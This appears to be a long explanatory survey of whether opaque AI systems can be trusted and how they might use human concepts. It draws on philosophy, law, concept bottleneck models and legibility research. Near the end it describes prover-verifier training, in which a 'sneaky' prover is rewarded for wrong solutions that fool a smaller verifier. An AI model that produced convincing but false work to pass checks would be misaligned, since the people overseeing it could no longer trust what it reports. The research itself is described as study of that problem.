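Nearly all the concepts in these experiments, such as brevity and flattery, were human ones that the researchers chose in advance. The closest to a machine's own concept was a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time after learning the word, compared with 28% when it saw a few examples in the prompt. The grandmasters had to learn from a model, but these experiments taught words to a model and didn't test whether a person could learn to recognise such answers.

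### Would this work in science?

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, and finds this unacceptable. He thinks tools that break such solutions into manageable pieces could solve the problem. Neural networks might do this themselves. *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Взгляд, summarizes these views from an extract of Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* (December 2026) that appeared in *MIT Technology Review*.

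According to the extract, Been Kim, who worked on both the chess study and the new words, showed in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting networks did not explain how the networks worked. She later gave up on describing a whole network and tried to pass on at least some of its knowledge. But she has doubts about extending the chess work to science. Chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart there, and scientists are unlikely to be satisfied with solving problems by a method they can't explain to colleagues.

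Both doubts are well founded. A grandmaster can win by finding the right move even if nobody can explain why it was right, but a biologist has to convince others, who will want to know what was measured and how to repeat it. Chess also supplies millions of positions that can be evaluated quickly and reliably, while a laboratory may need months to test one prediction. AlphaZero's search produces rejected plans to compare with the chosen one. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold outputs a shape without a list of worse alternatives, so researchers would have to construct the comparisons.

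Even in chess, people have learned only part of what they could from machines. Grandmasters who train with programs are stronger than any earlier generation, but Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* says the best programs still often play in ways that people can't fully understand. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare case, so far, where machines' discoveries have changed how people solve problems.

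Scientists may have more success with findings they can state in terms they already use. In January 2026 two companies, Goodfire and Prima Mente, reported that a model for detecting signs of Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood relied largely on the fragments' lengths. Length is a familiar concept, so other researchers can measure it in new patients without first studying examples from the network. They would still have to find out why the lengths differ.

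That case is closer to learning a new fact than a new concept. The chess lessons were meant to teach ideas that nobody could state so simply. Schut and colleagues think their method could be adapted to other systems, though they haven't tried it. A version for science would need specialists, examples they can inspect, and a test on new cases with a control group. The specialists would also need a way to tell their colleagues what they had learned, which the grandmasters never had to do.

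## Can a system be trusted if nobody understands how it reasons?

People who rely on a machine rarely have time to learn its concepts first. Biologists use protein structures from AlphaFold's database every day, although none of them can follow how the network predicted them. Some philosophers think this is reasonable as long as the predictions have a good record. Others think a good record is not enough when someone could lose their health or freedom because of a mistake.

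### A record instead of a reason

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make the philosophical case for relying on a system's track record. They write about computer simulations, but think much of their argument applies to other uses of computers. They start from Paul Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that justify its result. That person may have no access to the steps, or may be unable to check them all. AlphaFold 2 is opaque in the second way, because anyone can download it but nobody could check all its calculations.

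If people had to check every step, nobody could be justified in believing the result of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting Alvin Goldman's theory of reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a bad machine is luck and gives little reason to expect another. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

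Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher must be able to give reasons for thinking so, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations its makers had in mind, and validation checks its results against measurements.
- **Robustness.** Models with different designs give the same result, as when researchers compared two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
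- **History.** Similar methods have succeeded or failed before.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

AlphaFold does well on validation, as its results in the CASP contest showed. Verification hardly applies, because AlphaFold doesn't solve equations for folding. Agreement between AlphaFold and related models is only weak evidence of robustness, because they have so much in common. Each reason for trust also needs its own support. Someone who validates a prediction against a laboratory measurement has to trust the laboratory, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. But the same problem affects all scientific knowledge.

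Doctors have long relied on treatments' track records. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

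London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation when we know little about causes. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is simpler, some patients will go undiagnosed. He would allow a system only for the specific tasks on which it has passed tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. The tests should also be as demanding as drug trials, which measure whether patients get better. Many AI systems have only matched doctors' labels on stored images. London asks for trials in real clinical practice before hospitals adopt a system.

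### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A judge can give reasons for refusing bail, but those reasons don't describe what happened in the judge's brain. People also act on hunches they never mention. One researcher they quote says that human credit checkers are more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed applicant than for a dishevelled one.

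Zerilli and colleagues don't oppose a right to an explanation, but they think machines should explain decisions the way people usually do, by naming one or two deciding factors and saying why they matter. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that we normally explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, without mentioning neurons. An account of every weight in a network would be too long and technical to help someone challenge a decision.

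Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks that argument into two premises: opaque machines are at least as transparent as people, and if so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from machines. The first is doubtful because researchers can inspect a network in ways they can't inspect a judge. The second doesn't follow from the first. We may put up with opaque judges because there is no alternative and because different judges make different mistakes, whereas one flawed program can make the same mistake in every court in the country.

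In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard for two kinds of situation. Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody needs a description of every internal step, but this doesn't show that a record alone is enough.

### When a good average misleads

A record is an average over past cases, and an average can hide a group of cases on which the system does badly. Suppose that a program looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its makers test it on 1,000 of them (the numbers are invented):

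| Scanner | X-rays | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| New model | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Both | 1,000 | 941 | 94.1% |

The overall figure is the average of the other two, weighted by how common each scanner is:

*0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.941*

The makers can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 94.1%. But the program is right only 50% of the time on X-rays from the new scanner, so a clinic that buys only new scanners will get wrong results for half its patients.

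The makers can solve this problem by reporting results for each scanner separately, and 100 X-rays are enough to reveal such a large difference. But they can only do this if they suspect the scanner matters. Under Goldman's theory, we should expect success in similar situations, but we can't tell from the record which situations count as similar. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A confidence score for each case helps, as it does with AlphaFold, but the network also learned from familiar cases how to produce those scores.

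One real network that predicted disease from X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on some of the images and refers to the X-ray machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease in one hospital and be useless in another. Someone who could see that the network relied on this word could predict the failure, whereas the network's track record would show it only afterwards.

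### Rudin's case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses that example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) to argue against relying on black boxes. She doesn't think that adding an explanation solves the problem. The explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model trained to imitate the black box. If the two always agreed, we could discard the black box. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which cases those are. Even a simpler model that matches all the black box's answers may reach them using different information, so it can be as unfaithful as the column sum printed by the lookup-table machine.

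Rudin would instead use models that people can understand directly. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as three rules that another program had found. Those rules predict that a person will be arrested within two years if they are

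- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

A defendant could check this prediction in a few seconds. Complicated forms also invite mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is

*1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73*

so nearly three-quarters of the forms would contain an error. Many of these errors would make little difference, but Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes decided whether a person got bail.

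She also rejects the idea that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand, at least when each input has a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by 1% at most. Being able to read the model helped her team much more than the choice of method, because they could find and correct mistakes in the data.

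Rudin's proposed law would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an understandable model performs equally well. It would rule out COMPAS but not AlphaFold, since no one has an understandable structure predictor that is as accurate. Rudin and London therefore disagree less than they seem to. London objects to giving up accuracy, which Rudin thinks is rarely necessary. They disagree mainly about cases such as medical images, where a black box may be more accurate than any model a doctor could understand.

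Some papers take positions between the two. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. That is plausible if the doctors know the explanations are approximate.

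Rudin's simple models don't have to reason like people, either. The three rules use ordinary concepts such as age and prior offences, but a program found them by searching a vast number of possible rule lists. Few judges would decide a case by those rules alone.

### Can science know something that no person knows?

AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and researchers use most of them without testing them in a laboratory. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether these predictions count as scientific knowledge. She sets out three claims that all seem reasonable but can't all be true:

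1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An unconfirmed prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

These claims conflict because nobody has a general theory of how proteins fold. If AlphaFold's unconfirmed predictions are knowledge, then by the second claim they must follow from some known principle. The only candidate is a principle inside the network that no person can read, and by the third claim such a principle can't be scientific knowledge.

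The second claim fits ordinary cases well. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its orbit. An obvious objection is that knowing how often AlphaFold is right should be enough. Zakharova replies that someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets knows that it will very probably lose, but doesn't know that it will lose. She also imagines a guru who keeps correctly predicting Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. We wouldn't treat the guru's next prediction as scientific knowledge, however good the record.

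Zakharova instead gives up the third claim, using the philosopher Alexander Bird's account of knowledge. For Bird, scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise, not to individual minds. It must be expressible as a proposition, come from a process that tends to filter out errors, and feed into further work. A result in a library can be part of scientific knowledge even if no living person has it in mind. Zakharova goes further and argues that nobody ever needs to have had access to the result. On her view, if a machine wrote a paper, another machine reviewed it, and scientists built on its results, the paper would count as scientific knowledge.

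Her solution assumes, for the sake of argument, that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, 2024) offers some support for this assumption. Philosophers often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true, and Rowbottom and colleagues think similar reasoning applies to AlphaFold 2. But a network could represent something true, such as which residues evolve together, without containing a general principle of folding. The related models left drugs in pockets where they no longer fit, which is evidence against such a principle, at least for ligands.

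The lottery comparison also seems weaker than Zakharova suggests. Every ticket has the same odds, and nothing about a particular ticket shows that it will lose. AlphaFold's prediction depends on evidence about the particular protein, and its confidence varies from one protein to the next. We could therefore drop the second claim and accept high-confidence predictions as knowledge, without assuming that science knows a principle nobody can read. Zakharova considers a similar option and objects that it only tells us the predictions are reliable, which we already knew, but a biologist who needs a structure may not need to know more than that.

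Scientists often rely on methods they don't understand because they trust a colleague who does. Inkeri Koskinen has argued that with deep networks there may be no such colleague. *Of opaque oracles* presents AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample and concludes that relying on such systems raises no new problem of trust among scientists.

### Guessing what a machine can do

To use a track record well, people have to judge which new tasks resemble the old ones. We do this routinely with other people, as when we assume that a student who can solve a calculus problem can add. Such guesses often go wrong with machines, so it can matter whether a system is human-like even when nobody wants an explanation.

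Some people think we can't trust machines if nobody understands how they reason. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* describes AI systems as alien minds and argues that trust depends on shared norms and on being able to predict what others will do. But Kandul and colleagues (2023) point out that we can sometimes predict a system without understanding it, just by looking at how accurate it has been.

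Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how a better model can give worse results if people misjudge it. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the easier single-variable kind. A user has 100 questions of each type. She sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, gives it just those 100 questions and gets 100% right. The second model's success at advanced calculus convinces her that it can do all mathematics, so she gives it all 300 questions and gets 67% right. In general, the accuracy she gets is

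*accuracy in use = sum over questions of (share of her use) × (1 if the model is right, 0 if wrong)*

and her choice of questions depends on what she believes about the model.

To study these beliefs, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to another question and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their minds. The team trained a small language model on the judgments to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted that they would do so more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

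They then scored eight language models by how well these predicted human beliefs matched the models' actual answers. For each question, the score before rescaling is

*yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)*

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's confidence that it will be right, and *α* sets how much wrong answers matter. Someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure has an *α* of 99. Higher scores are better:

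| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes carried a small penalty and worst when they carried a large one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But the gap in the right-hand column is tiny. With such a large *α*, the score is roughly one minus people's average confidence in the model on the questions it gets wrong, which puts that confidence at about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. A gap this small could be due to chance in a test of 500 sampled pairs, and it is based on predicted beliefs rather than people's actual decisions. The experiment is better evidence that people generalise in predictable ways than that stronger models are riskier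 to use.

Other experiments support the general idea. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) had people predict ChatGPT's answers to maths problems where its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty, and seeing many results didn't stop them. People make a similar mistake about preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose.

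How a machine fails also affects whether people trust it. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier research in which people distrusted detection systems, and underestimated their reliability, after the systems missed things that looked easy to see. Such distrust can lead people to reject a detector that makes fewer mistakes than they would. But a strange mistake can also be a warning that the system relies on something unexpected, like the word "portable".

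People would be better at guessing what machines can do if machines succeeded and failed on the same problems as people. But it may be easier to make machines seem less human. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, making the AI system appear less human reduced the chance that participants would rely on it too much. A machine that talks like a person but fails in unfamiliar ways misleads users about what it can do.

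### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends on strict definitions:

- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer. It may say "don't know".
- It is **trusted** by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
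- It has **human-level reasoning** if, whenever a person can provably solve a problem, it has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove this for several kinds of problem, including whether a computer program will eventually stop. In the simplest version, an AI system *A* always replies when asked about a program. We write a program *G* that queries *A* about whether *G* will stop. *G* then runs forever if the reply is yes, and stops at once if it is anything else.

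An accurate *A* can't answer that *G* will stop, because *G* would then run forever. It can't answer that *G* will run forever either, because *G* would then stop. It therefore has to answer "don't know", and *G* stops. People who assume that *A* is accurate can work out that *G* will stop, so they can solve a problem that *A* can't. The proof adapts results by the logician Kurt Gödel and the mathematician Alan Turing.

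We can play a similar trick on a person. Suppose we ask Bob, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" He is wrong whether he says yes or no. If Bob is careful, he says nothing, and a bystander who trusts him to be careful can correctly predict that he won't say no. The bystander can do this because the question is about Bob's answer, not because the bystander is cleverer than Bob. Panigrahy and Sharan likewise don't claim that people reason better than machines in general.

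The theorem also applies to a system whose every step people understand, so it doesn't show that people should avoid relying on black boxes. Its definition of human-level reasoning concerns only which problems the system can solve, so a system that used human concepts and steps could still face the same limit. Ordinary trust is also weaker than the kind the theorem uses, since a biologist who relies on AlphaFold expects some of its predictions to be wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan partly address this with a version for systems that give probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones. But that proof also uses a specially constructed program, and they acknowledge that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

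### Proofs that nobody has to follow

The clearest example of trust without shared reasoning comes from mathematics. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with Samuel Ferguson, that relied on extensive computer calculation. A panel of 12 referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales and a large team then rewrote the whole proof so that proof-checking programs could verify it, and finished in 2014.

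A proof checker such as Lean works the same way whoever wrote the proof. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. AI systems now write proofs of famous open problems in this form. A proof may use ideas that no mathematician has had, but if it passes, the theorem is true. People don't need to trust the AI system, only the checker, which is small enough for experts to examine and has been used for years.

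People do have to understand the theorem itself. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative when *a* and *b* are natural numbers. Someone who had ordinary subtraction in mind would have a correct proof, but not of the theorem they meant. The person and the machine must share the concepts in the theorem's statement, such as "sphere" or "minus", but the proof can use concepts that are completely foreign to the person.

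Few other subjects have programs that can certify a claim. A biologist can understand the claim that a protein has a certain shape, but no program can certify it, so somebody has to measure the protein or rely on AlphaFold's track record.

### Solved but not understood

A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but mathematicians may care more about understanding. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. The signatories, who include Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

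Mathematicians may object to a proof that nobody understands even when it is correct, because they value a hard problem partly for the ideas people develop while working on it, which often help with other problems. Such a proof gives them one new fact to build on but none of those ideas. This loss may be temporary. A formal proof sets out every step, so people can study it later and look for the ideas in it, which is harder to do with a structure predictor's weights.

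In science, a lack of understanding could also make discoveries harder to use. Asimov Press uses the term "legibility problem" for the risk that people won't be able to understand the knowledge AI systems produce, as distinct from how the networks work internally. A medical discovery has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before it becomes a treatment. It might never be used if an AI system expressed it in concepts nobody shared or buried it among millions of other results.

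People can use a discovery without knowing its mechanism. The same essay gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken even though scientists still don't fully understand how it works. A doctor needs to know which drug to give, at what dose and for which disease, and a regulator needs trial results. As with a formal proof, people have to understand the claim even if they can't follow the reasons for it. But metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, and the essay predicts that AI discoveries will lack that history. It proposes places to store and question AI findings, and systems built to explain them. Such systems could help people choose what to test, though a convincing explanation could be as misleading as a model's account of how it added two numbers.

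### What European law requires

When a machine helps decide whether someone gets a loan or a job, that person may want an explanation, however accurate the machine has been. Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Zerilli and colleagues worried in 2018 that such rules could lead to demands for a system's internal workings.

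The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the rule in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not be relied on to pay. The Court ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. It might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see.

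The explanation must be faithful and legible, but it doesn't have to show that the system reasoned like a person. A company can find out how a higher income would have changed a credit score by rerunning the program with that income, without looking inside it. Rudin thinks such explanations are inadequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would alter the result may differ from person to person.

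Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them using certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

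Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, so it is less clear whether it was postponed too. Even if it was not, it may have little effect before December 2027, because it depends on the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk.

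Neither law requires human-like reasoning or gives anyone a right to an explanation of a protein structure. The laws could still favour systems that use familiar concepts. A bank can tell a customer that she would have got the loan with a higher income, but it would not help her to learn that one of the network's thousands of unnamed features was too active.

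## Should systems be built to use human concepts, and what does it cost?

People can try to build a system that uses human concepts from the start, rather than trust one they can't follow. Brenden Lake and colleagues made an influential case for this in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). One of their examples was a network that learned to play Atari video games. It practised each game for about 924 hours, compared with about two hours for the professional player whose scores served as the benchmark. A person who can play a game can also switch at once to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, whereas the network would have needed retraining. Lake and colleagues thought people could do this because they understand a game in terms of objects, causes and other players' aims. Large language models can now follow a change of goal like this even though nobody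 built such concepts into them, which weakens this part of the argument.

Later arguments focus more on working with people than on learning quickly. *Building Machines That Learn and Think with People* (Katherine Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls for machines that understand their users, that users can understand, and that share the users' picture of the world. Ying and colleagues add that people predict one another by imagining what the other is thinking. This should work better, and take less effort, with a machine that behaves as people do. If users can see which concept led to a mistake, they may be able to correct it. Researchers have built several kinds of system on these ideas, so we can check how well they work and what drawbacks they have.

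### Correcting a concept by hand

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. One network turns the input into scores for a list of concepts that people have chosen, and a second turns those scores into an answer:

*input → concepts → answer*

The second network receives only the concept scores, not the input. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested this design on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the model scored ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, then rated the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. For the birds, it scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, then chose one of 200 species.

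Suppose that the second step for the X-rays were a simple formula (the numbers are invented):

*severity = 0.2 + 0.7 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs*

If the model scores narrowing at 1 and bone spurs at 2, it predicts a severity of 1.9. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and sees that the supposed spur is only a flaw in the image. She changes that score to 0, and the prediction falls to 0.9. She doesn't need to retrain the model or know anything about its weights.

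The design did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. The typical error was 0.42 for the best bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary network, and correcting two concepts lowered the bottleneck error to about 0.3. One version matched the ordinary network with a quarter of the training data. On the birds, the best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate, getting 19.9% of the species wrong compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

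Human concepts also helped when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background, so that all the robins might appear against the sky, and then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% wrong and the best bottleneck models 48.2%, so the bottleneck reduced the problem seen with the wolves in the snow but didn't solve it. It helped because a concept like wing colour applies to many species and so appeared against many backgrounds, which made it harder for the model to confuse wing colour with background.

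In these tests, a program rather than a radiologist or birdwatcher supplied the right value for each concept. For the birds, it used the usual value for the species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, the program treated every crow as having them. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic, since real experts make mistakes and real birds vary.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

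The named concepts in a bottleneck can carry information beyond what their names describe. A score for bone spurs, for example, is a number rather than a yes or no. During training, the first network might learn to give spurs 0.90 on X-rays from one hospital and 0.95 on X-rays from another. If patients at the second hospital tend to have worse arthritis, the second network can use the difference to improve its answers. A reader would see only that the model had found a spur. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, known as leakage, in 2021.

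The risk depends on how developers train the two networks. They can train them separately, or together by minimising

*error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts*

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With a small λ, the model can improve its answers by changing what the concepts mean. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the model's scores with the true values made its answers slightly worse. The model had come to depend on scores that no longer matched the radiologists' concepts. The label "bone spur" was still there, but it had become one of the concepts that only look shared.

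Training the networks separately made corrections more effective, but the answers were slightly less accurate before any corrections. Koh and colleagues found a similar trade-off when the bird model passed its scores to the second network as probabilities instead of unrestricted numbers. Corrections worked better, but the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* that people may be able to read the concepts and still not understand how the model combines them. They replace the second network with a set of small decision trees. The trees also show which concepts are most worth checking, which is useful because a busy doctor won't check 112 concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) likewise tests models with a limit on how many concepts a person may correct.

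*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces a fixed list of scores with a written caption, which a text classifier uses to choose the answer. Adding a single concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong, including a rise from 60.6% to 72.8% for flowers. But the experimenters picked the added concept from the correct class, and a user who knew the class wouldn't need the classifier. The result shows that the concepts affect the answer, which is necessary for corrections to work, but not how much a person could help.

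The biggest practical drawback of the original design is that people have to label the concepts in the training data. Koh and colleagues think this is feasible in medicine, where doctors already examine the images. Labeling is impossible where nobody knows which concepts matter.

### Teaching image networks what people find similar

Developers can also train a network towards human concepts without forcing all its information through a list of them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started with people's odd-one-out judgments about 1,854 objects. That is far too few objects to retrain a large network, so the team adjusted a teacher network to imitate the judgments, then used it to generate many more judgments.

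If *x* is the list of numbers with which the teacher represents an image, the adjusted list is

*x′ = Wx + b*

where training chooses *W* and *b* so that the teacher's choices match people's. A penalty keeps *W* close to a simple rescaling, which preserves most of what the teacher already knew. The team also estimated how divided people would be over each triplet and trained the teacher to be equally unsure. The teacher then judged ten million triplets of new images, and other networks learned to match its judgments.

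The mismatch between teacher and student is

*p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃)*

where the *p*s are the teacher's probabilities for the three possible choices and the *q*s are the student's. If the teacher gives 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives 40%, 40% and 20%, the mismatch is about 0.18. It falls to zero when the two agree exactly.

The main improvement was in how networks grouped things into broad categories. Before training, one network placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, and afterwards it placed them near other animals. The team tested the networks on new human judgments:

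| Type of judgment | Agreement with people before | Agreement after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

The networks could agree with people more than people agreed with one another because the test compared the networks' choices with the majority choice. The networks also became unsure about the broad comparisons that people took longest to decide.

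The training also made the networks more useful. When they had to learn new classes from a single labelled picture of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. On a set of photographs that people find easy and image networks tend to get wrong, every network improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Because the tests compared the same networks before and after training, they are good evidence that the training caused the gains. But the tests used pictures of things such as pets, flowers and landscapes, which people are good at telling apart, so we can't tell from the results whether human similarity judgments would help with proteins.

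### Why a little likeness may not help

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found a U-shaped relationship between how similar 491 image networks were to people and how well they learned from a few examples. The most similar networks learned best, the least similar came next, and those in the middle did worst.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths explain this with a story about a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob. Alice describes a new object by telling Bob which of two familiar objects it is closer to, and repeats this with other pairs. If Bob sees the objects differently, some of her answers are wrong from his point of view. When a share *ε* of them are wrong, each answer carries

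*1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)*

bits of useful information. At *ε* = 0.1 this is 0.53 bits, so Bob needs nearly twice as many answers as a student who sees everything as Alice does. At *ε* = 0.5 it is zero, and he learns nothing. At *ε* = 0.9 it is 0.53 again, because Bob can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time.

The theory matches the U shape of the results, but it explains them less well. It puts the low point where a network agrees with people half the time, whereas Sucholutsky and Griffiths centred their U on the average network, which may agree with people more or less often than that. The left side of the U may also depend on particular designs. For example, the BEiT networks were all very unlike people and very good at learning from few examples. Similarity to people accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from one example, and the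 relationship was much weaker for handwritten digits than for photographs.

Muttenthaler and colleagues provide better evidence for training networks to be more human-like, because they changed how similar the networks were to humans and measured the effect. Sucholutsky and Griffiths's results suggest that making a network only partly more human-like could make it worse. They also think that some fields, including protein folding, need networks that match the laws of physics instead of human representations.

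### Training a model to show work that others can check

For language models, the usual aim is to make the written solution easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost impossible to understand. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

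The team then trained two models against each other. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions. The smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether a solution is correct. On each problem, the prover receives one of two roles:

- **Helpful:** it earns a reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier.
- **Sneaky:** it earns a reward for a wrong solution that convinces the verifier.

After each round, the verifier trains on both kinds of solution and becomes harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that the improved verifier will accept. In the main experiments, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

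By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they could judge the original model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. This is encouraging because no person had rated the solutions during training. But accuracy was lower than with training for correct answers alone. It was 60% rather than 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

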